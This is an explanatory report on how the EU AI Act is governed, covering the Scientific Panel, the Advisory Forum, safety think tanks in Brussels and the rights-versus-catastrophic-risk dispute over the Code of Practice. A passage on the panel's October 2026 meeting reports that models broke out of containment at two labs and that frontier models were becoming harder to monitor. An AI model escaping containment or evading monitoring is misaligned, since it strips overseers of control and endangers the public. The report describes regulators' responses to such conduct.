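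Even so, the Act's text, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, bars members from seeking or taking instructions from anyone, so the Commission cannot order them to drop an alert. The Office would also find it awkward to ignore a large majority of respected scientists, particularly if the model later caused harm. The panel cannot fine a company, restrict a model or compel the Office to do either, so its influence over a reluctant Office would come mainly from that potential embarrassment.

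### The Advisory Forum

On the same day, the Commission appointed a second body, the Advisory Forum, which is easily confused with the panel. The forum has 174 members from academia, civil society and industry, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). They include start-ups and smaller firms, and the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have permanent roles.

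The Forum advises on the whole AI Act, including technical standards and practical problems in applying it. Companies can sit on the Forum because it exists to collect the views of interested parties, whereas the panel judges companies and so must be independent of them. The Forum cannot issue qualified alerts.

The Forum elected two co-chairs at its second meeting, on 16 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe, a digital-rights group, is co-chair for the non-commercial members, and Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company, is co-chair for the commercial ones. The AI Office proposed subjects for advice, and the members discussed AI companions and AI agents.

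The leaders of the two bodies come from different policy backgrounds. The panel nominated Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Moës as vice-chair, both of whom have worked on risks from advanced AI. Digital-rights groups have a stronger position in the Forum, but they share it with industry. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Moës attended the November meeting to discuss how the bodies could work together.

### The special meeting of October 2026

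The panel's first known contribution to a case was a special meeting on 9 October 2026 with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president. It took place without an alert, after models had broken out of containment at OpenAI and Anthropic. The agenda covered loss of control, how far people can still monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.

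The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to the two companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor, as Uuk noted. This topic had been on the panel's October agenda, so the experts may have suggested it, but the Commission has not said which questions were theirs.

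On the day of the meeting, Virkkunen said publicly that the EU's existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue AI agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The panel had only just been asked to consider the incidents, so her statement is better read as a defence of the law than as a summary of scientific advice.

On 23 November, nearly six months after its members were appointed, the panel met in person for the first time, with some members online. It was still discussing the scope of its initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. The Commission's accounts of the panel's meetings up to then mention no qualified alert.

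### What part-time experts add to resident staff

The panel's clearest benefit is that it lets the AI Office consult people it could not easily hire. The Office's 2026 recruitment call was open only to EU citizens, while the panel includes Bengio, Brundage and nine other people from outside the EEA. It also includes senior researchers who would have had to give up a professorship or their own organisation to become contract agents. When the Office has a question about biological weapons or deceptive models, it can now consult people who work on the subject every day and have signed confidentiality declarations.

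The panel can support any national authority, which helps small countries that may have few people of their own who can test an advanced model. This benefit comes more from the panel's remit than from its geographical quota, because an authority in Malta needs an expert on its problem, who may well be Dutch or American.

Part-time experts are less useful when speed matters. In an analysis summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, Farrell pointed out that Britain's AI Security Institute published tests of cyber capabilities within six days during the debate over Anthropic's Mythos model. It could do so because it already had staff, tools and access. Farrell recommended that the EU combine this kind of technical expertise with its legal powers and also strengthen the Scientific Panel. A part-time panel cannot replace a testing team, but it can check the team's methods and point out what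 the team has missed.

The Commission has also contracted outside specialists, including METR, to help it recognise signs that models are escaping human oversight, according to The Irish Times (2026). Contractors have paid time and an agreed task, so they are probably better suited to routine technical work, but the panel can raise a danger the Commission has not asked about. METR is now involved in both, through its contract and through Chen and Wijk, so the Office's sources of advice are less separate than they appear.

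Very few people have probably moved to Brussels because of the panel. Members can attend meetings online, the Commission reimburses their travel, and they do not have to leave their jobs or homes. Abate is the only member known to have taken a post at the AI Office, and the Commission had been looking for a lead scientific adviser since 2024, well before the panel existed.

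## Which AI safety organisations work in Brussels, and what brought them?

Several think tanks and campaign groups concerned with frontier AI have staff in Brussels, though few people moved there for the Scientific Panel. The best known groups were there before the AI Office, so it wasn't what brought them. The Future of Life Institute hired its first EU staff in 2021, when the AI Act was still a proposal, and the Centre for Future Generations made Brussels its headquarters in 2023. The Office has since affected what these groups work on and whom they hire.

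### Who has an office, and who works from elsewhere

An organisation can campaign on the AI Act from another country, so a record of EU work does not prove that any of its staff live in Brussels. The table gives the earliest firm date for each organisation's EU activity.

| Organisation | Earliest dated EU activity | Presence in Brussels | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Future Society | 2018, register entry | Office, with staff elsewhere too | Policy memos and advice |
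| Future of Life Institute | 2021, first EU staff | Resident staff | AI Act website and newsletter |
| Centre for Future Generations | 2023, Brussels headquarters | Headquarters | Reports and briefings |
| CEPS | 2023 or earlier, AI policy papers | Headquarters | Policy research |
| ControlAI | November 2023, AI Act campaign | Works mainly from Britain | Briefings for lawmakers |
| SaferAI | April 2025 or earlier, standards work | Works from France | Ratings of AI companies |
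| AI Standards Lab | November 2025, workshop | Visiting events | Work on AI safety standards |
| Arq | 2026, split from the Centre for Future Generations | Headquarters | *Europe 2031* scenario |

In January 2022, Mark Brakel and Risto Uuk introduced themselves on an online forum as the **Future of Life Institute**'s whole EU team and advertised for a third member. Brakel had been a Dutch diplomat, and Uuk had researched trustworthy AI for the European Commission. Uuk now leads the institute's EU work from Brussels, according to Tech Policy Press' *Risto Uuk*. Elon Musk is among the institute's backers, according to NEWS.am's summary of a Politico article.

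**The Future Society**, a non-profit, joined the Transparency Register in September 2018, but its entry shows how little such an entry can prove. Six years later, the organisation still gave its Boston head office as the address of its EU office, according to LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024), which reproduces the entry. Four people shared the EU work, equivalent to two full-time posts. The entry lists seven meetings with senior Commission staff, two of which look like the same meeting. Only one was in Brussels, and the rest were online.

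The Future Society had a Brussels office by August 2026, according to its job advertisement *AI Governance Roles, European Team* (2026). But it preferred candidates based anywhere in Europe and treated a willingness to live in Brussels as "a plus". One of its senior associates first came as a Talos fellow, according to Tech Policy Press' *Kathrin Gardhouse*.

Five donors supplied almost all of The Future Society's €2 million budget in 2023. The largest, DALHAP Investments, gave €750,000. The Future of Life Institute, also one of the main organisations working on frontier AI in Brussels, gave €365,000, or about 18%, so the two are less independent of each other than they appear.

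Steven Schuurman, a technology entrepreneur, and Laurens de Groot, a social entrepreneur, had the idea for the **Centre for Future Generations** (CFG) in 2021. By its own account, CFG opened an office in Rotterdam in 2022 and set up its Brussels headquarters in 2023. Companyweb's *Information about CFG* dates its Belgian registration to May 2023 and lists 10.9 employees in Belgium in 2024.

The Centre for Future Generations had the equivalent of 35 full-time staff and spent €7.28 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Much of that went to its work outside AI, on biotechnology, neurotechnology and technologies that could cool the climate. Its *Advanced AI* page listed eight people in the AI team.

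The Centre for Future Generations got its seed money from the Dreamery Foundation, part of Schuurman's philanthropy, and the Tanka Foundation. The money covers basic costs for five years, according to the Centre's *Our funding*. Later donors include the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which also gave The Future Society €377,000 in 2023. In 2025 the Centre spent €1.7 million more than it received and covered the gap from reserves, as it had planned. By June 2026 it had moved its AI programme into a new foundation, **Arq**, under Max Reddel, who had directed the programme.

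**CEPS** is a general Brussels think tank that also works on subjects such as defence (CEPS, *Annual Report 2025*, 2026). In November 2023 its director of research co-wrote a paper on European AI policy for a group of experts who advise the Commission (Renda and Balland, *United Europe of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). By September 2026 CEPS was also publishing on catastrophic risk, so the subject had spread beyond specialist groups. CEPS's *Europe needs a more strategic approach for tackling AI risks* (2026) described an increasingly divisive debate.

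**ControlAI**, which campaigns on the danger of human extinction from superintelligent AI, has worked on EU law without an obvious base in Brussels. In November and December 2023 it campaigned against exempting foundation models, an earlier name for general-purpose models, from the AI Act, according to a campaign list copied by Longterm Wiki. It has worked mainly in Britain. The *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) reported that it had one employee in Canada and one in Germany in March 2026. In its *2025 Impact report*, ControlAI planned to establish itself in all the other G7 countries, which would take it to Paris and Rome but not necessarily to Brussels.

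Pour Demain, interface and Apollo Research also take part in EU debates about frontier AI. Pour Demain proposed a staffing target for the AI Office, a researcher at interface commented on its hiring problems, and two people known for their work at Apollo Research sit on the Scientific Panel. None of this requires staff in Brussels, so it does not show whether the three organisations have any there.

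The specialist teams in Brussels are small. The Future of Life Institute had two people there in 2022, The Future Society had two full-time posts in 2024, and the Centre for Future Generations has a team of eight. The total of 12 is less than a third of the staff of the Office's safety unit. These figures come from different years, and the first two organisations have since advertised more jobs, so the present total is probably higher.

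### The Future of Life Institute's website and newsletter

The Future of Life Institute's best-known product in Brussels is a reference website, artificialintelligenceact.eu, which its staff had set up by early 2022. Uuk said it contained the main text of the proposed law, its annexes, some analyses and the latest developments. He wanted it to be useful both to the general public and to people who followed the law closely. The site now also has practical guides, including the advice on jobs at the AI Office and a page on technical standards. It is among the top search results for the AI Act, according to Tech Policy Press.

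Uuk also writes *The EU AI Act Newsletter* every two weeks. Issue 57 came out on 22 July 2024, according to the episode dates of the audio version, and by November 2026 he had reached issue 115. The newsletter has more than 50,000 subscribers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Risto Uuk*.

The site and its fortnightly newsletter are an inexpensive way for a small team to become known. Visitors checking the wording of an article may also read the organisation's analysis, and subscribers receive its selection of news. The web address does not include the organisation's name, so a hurried reader could mistake it for an official site, although the Future of Life Institute's *About us* page clearly states who runs it. The number of subscribers measures reach rather than influence, since it does not show how many of them work in the EU institutions or have changed their minds.

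The team also did conventional advocacy. In its first year it published a position paper on the Act and a paper on manipulation by AI, and sent the Commission comments on liability for harm caused by AI. It contacted national governments, including Sweden, Estonia, Belgium, the Netherlands and France. Brakel and Uuk could not cover all the member states, so they tracked which countries would hold the Council's rotating presidency. The country with the presidency chairs most of the talks between governments. France held it in 2022, followed by Czechia and Sweden.

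According to the Future of Life Institute, Uuk contributed to the Act's provisions on general-purpose AI and systemic risk. Politico's reporting is better evidence because it came from outside the institute. As summarised by NEWS.am, Politico reported that the institute had influenced some of the most controversial parts of the Act and had won arguments against Google and Microsoft. Most people agreed that it had been effective, though some worried that it drew attention from more pressing problems to unlikely ones. Neither account separates the institute's influence from that of politicians and researchers who wanted the same provisions.

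### How the Centre for Future Generations used a comparison of safety institutes

The Centre for Future Generations mostly works by publishing reports and promoting them through opinion articles, private briefings and public events, and it took the same approach to the AI Office. In autumn 2024 it published *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, which compared the Office with government bodies in Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and France. The researchers read public documents and interviewed staff at several institutes, as well as other people who studied them. They recorded each body's origins, budget, parent organisation and goals.

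They also counted the days between the announcement of each body's leadership and its first important hires, and found the AI Office well behind the British and US institutes. Petropoulos and Reddel repeated this comparison from the research brief in their shorter article on the adviser's post.

The US institute had $10 million for 2024/25, less than a fifth of the AI Office's starting budget, which the Commission had taken from existing budgets. The institute still filled its senior safety post much faster than the Office did, so a lack of money cannot be the main reason for the Office's delay.

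The Centre's conclusion was more debatable. It wrote that the Office was not really a safety institute, because the Commission had designed it as a regulator and added that role later. It suggested that the Office might do better to focus on enforcing the law and leave risk assessment to a new body, perhaps a "CERN for AI", a shared European research centre named after the physics laboratory near Geneva. In January 2025 the Centre published a blueprint for such a body, *Building CERN for AI*, so its criticism of the Office supported its own largest proposal. The criticism may still be right, but a new institution was only one possible remedy.

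The Centre's researchers prepared the blueprint by studying agencies modelled on ARPA, the American defence research agency, and adapting the design to advanced AI. The Centre discussed the idea at a workshop with the news outlet Euractiv the same month, and an Italian financial newspaper covered the cost estimates in February. The Centre says in its annual report that the blueprint helped move the idea to the top of the EU agenda. But Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had raised the idea in 2024, before the Centre published anything on it, so the Centre added detail to a proposal that already had powerful support.

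### SaferAI and the technical standards

Organisations can also influence the AI Act through technical standards, though this is slower and a Brussels office matters less for it. Harmonised standards turn the law's general requirements into technical specifications that companies can follow to help show that they comply. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, according to the European Commission's *Understanding standardisation AI Act*.

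Most participants join the committee through their country's standards body, which sends a delegation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Standard setting*, a few European organisations that represent small firms, trade unions, consumers or environmental interests can comment without joining a national body, and some EU funding is available to them. AI safety organisations fit none of these groups, so they usually have to go through a national body.

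SaferAI took that route. Its founder, Siméon Campos, is a technical expert at CEN-CENELEC and its international counterpart ISO/IEC, according to SCAI's *Siméon CAMPOS* (2025). The organisation also rates how well leading AI companies manage risk, so it brings a method for judging companies to a committee writing risk management standards. In November 2025, SaferAI representatives attended the committee's 13th plenary meeting as members of national delegations, alongside around 200 registered participants from 22 European countries. The meeting was held in Copenhagen, according to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

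Attendance lets SaferAI argue over the wording, but is not evidence that it changed any. The standards in preparation cover high-risk systems, such as hiring software, rather than frontier models, which are the field's main concern. SaferAI may still benefit if good practice in risk management carries over between the two.

The Future Society also takes part in this work. Its executive director, Nicolas Moës, is a Belgian representative on JTC 21 and an ISO committee, according to a biography published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He already worked in Brussels policy before joining The Future Society, covering technology at the think tank Bruegel.

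AI Standards Lab tries to speed up the writing of AI safety standards by bringing together experts from different countries. On 3 November 2025 it helped run an evening workshop in Brussels where people wrote their own submissions to an EU consultation on either AI incident reporting or biotechnology. Effective Altruism Belgium's *Help Shape EU Policy* shows 26 people signed up. A workshop like this can add informed comments to a consultation, but officials may give them less weight if they notice that many came from the same event.

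### Did the AI Office draw them?

In January 2024, the Commission decided to set up the AI Office. By then the Future of Life Institute had EU staff, the Centre for Future Generations had its Brussels headquarters, and ControlAI had run its campaign on the AI Act. The Future Society registered in 2018, before the Commission had proposed the Act. Politicians had been discussing a European AI agency before 2024, so the Centre could conceivably have moved in anticipation of one, but it gives a different reason.

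The Centre describes the EU as "the best available lever" for overseeing emerging technologies, because Brussels makes laws on global issues and sits at the heart of one of the world's most important markets. That reasoning applies equally to its work on biotechnology and brain devices, which has little to do with the AI Office. In early 2022 Brakel and Uuk gave two European priorities, reducing extreme risks from AI and regulating autonomous weapons. The AI Act was central to the first but does not cover military AI, so the second would have justified European staff even without the Act.

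There is better evidence that the Office affected what these organisations did later. The Future Society discussed the Office's set-up with a member of Commissioner Margrethe Vestager's cabinet in March 2024. The Future of Life Institute's job advertisement, *EU Policy Advocate/Lead*, was for a Brussels post leading its research on enforcing the rules for general-purpose AI. This is the clearest case, because the Office is responsible for enforcing those rules.

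It is harder to tell why The Future Society sought several people for its European team in August 2026, the month in which the Office gained its enforcement powers. Those powers may have prompted the hiring, but AI models had also improved enormously since 2024, and that alone could have persuaded donors to pay for more policy staff. The Future Society also seems to have had a wider purpose, since it asked analysts on its application form to assume that the final goal was an international agency able to prohibit unsafe AI development, and to explain how the EU could contribute to governance beyond Europe.

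Arq is the only organisation in the table that appeared after the Office opened. It split from CFG, a think tank already in Brussels. In *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home*, CFG attributed the split to the speed of the field and EU institutions' growing interest in artificial general intelligence. Arq's best-known work so far, *Europe 2031*, follows a fictional European civil servant who cannot get her superiors to invest in AI fast enough, and is not about the Office either. It was published on 11 June 2026 and circulated widely in EU policy circles, according to TechDefused's *Europe 2031 scenario goes viral and refocuses debate on EU AI sovereignty*.

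The scenario's recommendations drew both attention and criticism. In *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, Caudron accepted that the scenario's authors meant well but rejected their call for heavy investment in computing power. He wanted Europe to aim for the most useful AI models, not necessarily the most powerful. His argument is about industrial strategy and would probably have reached Brussels even if the Commission had no AI Office.

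The Office attracts technical organisations more directly, through its contracts. It selected FAR.AI, a safety research non-profit founded in 2022, to lead a consortium on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*). METR also has a Commission contract. These contracts give both organisations a reason to work on EU rules, but their researchers can do much of the work from where they already live.

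Arrival dates therefore rule out the Office as the original reason the earliest groups came to Brussels, but they cannot prove what caused later growth. They also leave out organisations that considered Brussels and stayed away, or came and left. If several had decided against Brussels before 2024 and reconsidered once the Office opened, the Office would have had more influence than this list suggests.

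### AI Safety Brussels and the meetups that followed

By 2024 several think tanks in Brussels worked on AI safety, but the city had no established community group with paid staff. The European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS) and members of Effective Altruism Belgium tried to start one, AI Safety Brussels. Gergő Gáspár, the network's co-director, proposed social events, university student groups, and courses for professionals. One reason he gave was that the AI Office and the wider field were both short of senior people.

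The organisers worried about doing harm. They considered the risks of starting a group "significantly higher" in Brussels than in other cities because of its importance for AI policy. They asked experienced people to look for weaknesses in their plan, and invited anonymous comments from anyone who thought the project would do more harm than good. They also decided not to seek meetings with people at institutions such as the European Parliament, a task they thought the think tanks could do better.

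Gáspár did not say what could go wrong, but an enthusiastic volunteer who briefs an official poorly, or exaggerates a danger, could make that official less willing to meet the next safety researcher. The policy world in Brussels is small, and the press was already interested in the field's connections. Politico's article linked the Future of Life Institute to what NEWS.am rendered as a controversial ideology popular among technology billionaires. A badly run group could have made such suspicions worse for the whole field.

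ENAIS then looked for a founding director to work 20 to 40 hours a week and start programmes in early 2025. It hoped to pay €80,000 to €120,000 before tax, but had not yet secured the money. It is unclear whether anyone took the job. The AI safety evenings announced in 2026 had other organisers.

One of them was BlueDot Impact, the training organisation whose courses safety employers recommend. On 23 February 2026 it held a meetup at Commons Hub Brussels, a community centre, about a report on Europe and artificial general intelligence. The Centre for Future Generations had produced the report with RAND Europe and researchers at several universities and institutes. They thought AI could plausibly match people at most cognitive work between 2030 and 2040, and called for a European preparedness plan, according to BlueDot Impact's *Brussels AI Safety Meetup*. The event page showed that 47 people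 had signed up.

The Brussels AGI Collective, a community of policy experts, researchers and civil society leaders, held at least two evenings at the same place that June:

- On 2 June David Janků presented *AI preparedness*, a report he had led at the Centre for Future Generations before moving to Arq. It set out 20 policy options meant to work in five different futures, from a plateau in AI progress to systems that improve themselves. Brussels AGI Collective's *Future-Proofing Europe* shows 34 sign-ups and support from BlueDot.
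- On 24 June two of Arq's staff discussed *Europe 2031*, and 58 people signed up, according to Brussels AGI Collective's *Europe 2031*.

These are sign-up numbers, so fewer people may have come. All three evenings featured work by the Centre for Future Generations or by its former AI team at Arq. This suggests the meetups relied heavily on one group of researchers for material, at least in the first half of 2026. The Centre also attracts bigger audiences on its own, with more than 250 people at its conference in October 2025.

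The organisers of the EA Summit in Brussels on 7 February 2026 planned a broader programme of talks and workshops on AI governance, biosecurity and animal welfare at Flagey, a cultural centre, according to Effective Altruism's *EA Summit*. They wanted people with professional experience in EU institutions, think tanks, consultancies and non-profits, and designed the day for those who knew little about effective altruism. Staff of established effective altruism organisations could come as speakers or mentors. Of these events, the summit came closest to the contact with officials that the founders of AI Safety Brussels had been careful about, although people had to apply to attend.

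## How do digital-rights groups and catastrophic-risk groups work together, and where do they clash?

Digital-rights groups were already well established in the debate when think tanks concerned with frontier AI joined it. Both camps want an AI Act that large companies cannot ignore, and in March 2025 organisations from both jointly opposed weakening the Code of Practice. They disagree about which harms should take priority. Some digital-rights groups also distrust the other camp's funding and ideas, especially its ties to effective altruism.

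### What each camp asks of the AI Act

European Digital Rights (EDRi) is a network of digital-rights organisations, and Access Now is an international group that defends people's rights online. Both campaigned for bans on uses of AI that they consider incompatible with human rights, such as facial recognition in public places. AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation, investigates how automated decisions affect people and develops methods for assessing an AI system's impact on fundamental rights. BEUC represents national consumer organisations and wants people harmed by AI to be able to complain and claim compensation. Most of these demands concern AI systems and their uses.

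The catastrophic-risk groups focus on the rules for models. The Future of Life Institute wanted the Act to cover general-purpose AI and now works on enforcement. The Future Society has called for full enforcement of the frontier rules, Pour Demain wants more people to supervise the models, and ControlAI fought against exempting them.

The law treats AI systems and models separately, so digital-rights groups and catastrophic-risk groups can often campaign on different articles without getting in each other's way. For the same reason, the Digital Omnibus affected them unequally. It postponed the high-risk rules, which matter most to digital-rights groups, but did not change the timetable for general-purpose models. The groups' concerns overlap on systemic risk, which the law defines to include harm to fundamental rights as well as to public safety.

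### AlgorithmWatch's objection to longtermism

AlgorithmWatch set out its disagreement with catastrophic-risk groups in a September 2025 position paper, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. Loi and colleagues accept that long-term risks from AI are real and deserve attention, and in a footnote they approve of AI companies' tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. But they argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence take up too much of the debate while highly capable models already need governing. They attribute this focus partly to two schools of thought, effective altruism and longtermism.

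Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Its supporters fund malaria nets and campaigns against factory farming as well as AI safety. Many of them are longtermists. The modest form of longtermism says that future people matter too, while the strong form says that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions. Loi and colleagues accept the modest form and reject the strong one. They also describe effective altruists as widely committed to utilitarian-style impartial calculation and to a narrow view of reason taken from economics. Many effective altruists would dispute that description.

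### Is superintelligence inevitable?

The paper's first charge is technological determinism. Loi and colleagues cite OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's statement that his company knew how to build AGI. They also quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, two writers associated with effective altruism, who argued that AI trends would have to "effectively grind to a halt" for business to continue as usual. AlgorithmWatch argues that once policymakers accept that AGI is coming, they ask how to make it safe and stop asking whether anyone should build it, or under what constraints.

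Catastrophic-risk groups can reply that their own campaigns would be pointless if the technology were inevitable. ControlAI wants governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, and The Future Society's recruiters have treated an international power to prohibit unsafe AI as the final goal. MacAskill and Moorhouse also made their forecast conditional on trends continuing. The Code of Practice uses conditional forecasts too. It requires companies to estimate when their models will reach the next tier of risk, and to explain the assumptions and uncertainties, so that safeguards can be planned in advance.

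The charge is fair when aimed at executives who present AGI as a settled matter of engineering. It also applies in part to researchers who study how to align superintelligence without asking whether it should exist. But it doesn't apply to the organisations that lobby to slow or stop AI, which include some of the best-known catastrophic-risk groups in the EU debate.

### Small probabilities and very large numbers

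AlgorithmWatch's second charge, false precision, concerns how a strong longtermist might calculate a policy's value, by multiplying the probability that it prevents a disaster by the number of lives at stake. Suppose that 10^16 people could live in the future if humanity survives. A policy that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million would then save ten billion lives on average. That is more than the number of people alive today, so by this calculation the policy would outweigh any that helps only the present generation.

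Loi and colleagues object that nobody knows the probability of an AGI catastrophe. Researchers estimate it by polling experts for their personal judgements, which can't be checked through repeated trials like the odds of a coin toss. Loi and colleagues also suspect that these methods favour dangers with a short, simple chain of causes. Human rights violations could also lead to a catastrophe by eroding democracy and leaving governments unable to cooperate, but that path is harder to model. They concede that this suspicion needs empirical research.

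Part of the charge is open to challenge. The paper says that expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, "ideally works with objective probabilities", but a classic version published by the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954 is based on personal probabilities. Governments also lack reliable frequencies for war between nuclear powers, yet they prepare for it. The case for prevention doesn't depend on future generations, because a 1% chance of killing everyone now alive amounts to about 80 million deaths on average.

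If the chance is one in a million, though, the same calculation gives about 8,000 expected deaths. AlgorithmWatch is right that the result depends almost entirely on a probability nobody can measure, and that is a good reason not to let such calculations override everything else.

Criticism of calculations about the far future is a weaker argument against the EU's rules on catastrophic risk, which do not rely on them. Companies that sign the Code accept the precautionary principle for risks that the available data cannot yet fully assess, and they define their risk tiers mostly by what a model can do. Testing whether a model helps people make a biological weapon is useful regardless of one's views about the far future.

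### Whose priorities look neutral?

Almost everyone agrees that human extinction would be bad, so an organisation that works to prevent it can seem above politics. Loi and colleagues call this an illusion of neutrality. Dignity and justice are hard to express as numbers, so they count for little in a calculation of lives saved. On a rights-based view, a benefit to some people cannot justify violating the basic rights of others. Loi and colleagues also think that a focus on extinction lets policymakers avoid harder democratic questions, such as who has power over AI and who bears its burdens.

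Someone who works on catastrophic risk could answer that a biological attack violates its victims' right to life, and that people don't have to be utilitarians to want to prevent it. They could add that every ranking of harms reflects values, including one that puts discrimination first.

This is a good defence of working on catastrophic risk, but it also implies that AlgorithmWatch's main point is right. If every ranking of risks is a political choice, the people who make one should defend it as such. Of the criticisms, this one applies most directly to the Code, because the drafters had to decide which risks every company must assess.

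### Money, companies and the US administration

The last charge is that longtermism and effective altruism receive "outsized resources". Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, the American funder now called Coefficient Giving, had directed $336 million to AI safety research. They also say that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed a staff member with the US senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading work on AI policy. The placement is evidence of access, but not evidence that the fellow changed the senator's mind or that the fellowship had anything to do with his later role.

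The $336 million alone cannot show that the funding is out of proportion, because the paper gives no comparable total for digital-rights work. The best evidence on digital-rights funding is a survey of grant recipients in *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023), by the European AI & Society Fund, which pools money from foundations and gives it to civil society groups. The survey found a small and financially precarious field that relied heavily on the Open Society Foundations, Bosch and Luminate. Many groups said that without further grants they would have to cut their AI work sharply or end it. Some could offer staff only short contracts.

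The European AI & Society Fund also complained about the Future of Life Institute's place in Brussels. The institute had coordinated a well-publicised open letter on AI in spring 2023. The Fund warned that many policymakers would mistake the institute's position for the "civil society view" and overlook groups that work on fundamental rights and with affected communities. It also wrote, without giving figures, that most of the institute's funding came from Elon Musk's foundation.

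The European AI & Society Fund raises money for digital-rights work, so it has an interest in showing that the field needs more funding. Its findings are also more than three years old. The Fund supported 30 organisations in 2023 and 60 in 2025, according to its summary of its annual report. Still, catastrophic-risk groups such as The Future Society also depend on a few donors.

AlgorithmWatch is less convincing about who benefits. Loi and colleagues argue that talk of superintelligence costs AI companies nothing, because profits continue if the technology stays under control and no longer matter if it does not. But binding rules on catastrophic risk do cost companies money and can delay a product. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a brief for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, reports that industry strongly opposed strict measures on both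 risks and copyright during the drafting of the Code.

The paper also links the two schools of thought to the US administration's political activity, a claim that looks wrong a year later. In September 2026, senior figures in the Trump administration attacked effective altruism, as Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. They accused it of promoting AI "doom", according to Forlini (2026) in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*.

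Closeness to AI companies is a more serious problem, and some people who want to stop advanced AI now raise it too. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that effective altruists have too many ties to these companies to restrain them, and are too willing to let AI take charge of the future. Williams and AlgorithmWatch agree on this point, although he is more worried about superintelligence.

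From these four charges, Loi and colleagues conclude that the near-term and long-term perspectives are "structurally at odds", because strong longtermism will always override present concerns. That may be true of the philosophy, but it is not true of every organisation, since two groups that work on frontier AI had campaigned for fundamental rights six months before the paper appeared.

### Effective altruists in the safety unit

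In March 2026 the dispute reached the AI Office's staff. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, a comment article for the regulatory news service MLex, that many officials in the Office's safety unit "have effective altruism links" and that the movement's focus on catastrophe was gaining influence there. Bertuzzi contrasted the movement with a tradition of AI ethics based on human rights, and suggested that the outcome of the dispute could affect how the Office regulates companies.

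MLex's public summary of the article names no officials, gives no number and does not explain what counts as a link. The word could cover people as different as a committed member of the movement, a researcher whose university post depended on an Open Philanthropy grant, and someone who once took a course. The summary also describes effective altruism as aiming at humanity's long-term wellbeing, which fits longtermists better than the movement as a whole.

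The claim has some independent support. Some alumni of the Talos Fellowship, which has its roots in the movement, work at the AI Office, though Talos has not said how many. Some of the unit's roughly 40 staff therefore probably have some connection to the movement, but the claim that "many" do is unconfirmed.

The safety unit's connections to effective altruism are easier to establish than any influence they have on its work. The law requires the unit to look for systemic risks, and eight months before the article appeared, the Code had made it compulsory to address four of them. Officials with no connection to effective altruism would therefore also have to spend much of their time on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A better test of influence would be how the unit handles risks where it has discretion, such as whether it objects when a company decides that discrimination is not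 a systemic risk of its model.

Neither the Commission nor any of the officials appears to have answered the claim publicly. Pisonero Hernández reported that Virkkunen later said most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, but this does not settle whether the claim is true, since people with technical backgrounds can also be effective altruists.

The Commission could answer much of the criticism without asking staff about their beliefs if it published general figures on where they worked before joining the unit.

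### How the Code ranked fundamental rights

The two sets of priorities clashed most concretely while the Code was being drafted. Each version had a main list of systemic risks, which included discrimination until March 2025.

| Version | Main list | Other rights risks |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, large-scale discrimination | Secondary |
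| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyberattacks, weapons, loss of human oversight, large-scale manipulation, large-scale illegal discrimination | "Additional risks for consideration" |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, manipulation | Optional, now including discrimination |
| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | Companies must consider them and decide whether they are systemic |

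The first list comes from a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2024), and the second comes from Filodiritto's *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis*. Torchio and Goodger write that the second draft had already made large-scale discrimination optional, but Filodiritto lists it among the risks that companies had to include.

CDT Europe objected even to the first draft, criticising the words "large-scale" and "illegal" (CDT, 2024). It argued that "large-scale" could lead companies to neglect discrimination against small minorities, whom the right to non-discrimination exists to protect. It also considered "illegal" risky because nobody yet knew how anti-discrimination law applied to AI models. The drafters kept both words in December.

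Some in the industry shared the worry about priorities. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models, warned in *EU AI Act*, its response to the first draft, that work on more speculative categories of risk could leave better-evidenced risks short of resources. In its response to the third draft, *EU AI Act* (2025), it complained that the chairs had enshrined two of the most problematic categories of risk while reducing transparency.

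The third draft provoked the strongest reaction. In *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) wrote that the draft's optional list included privacy, freedom of expression, non-discrimination, child sexual abuse material and threats to democratic processes. Two of the three had taken part in the drafting, and Caroli had helped write the AI Act as a parliamentary adviser. The politicians who had negotiated the Act also protested to Virkkunen in a public letter. The CAIDP, a research group on AI and democratic values, said the text was moving away from the spirit of the law.

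### Three reasons for the change, and the replies

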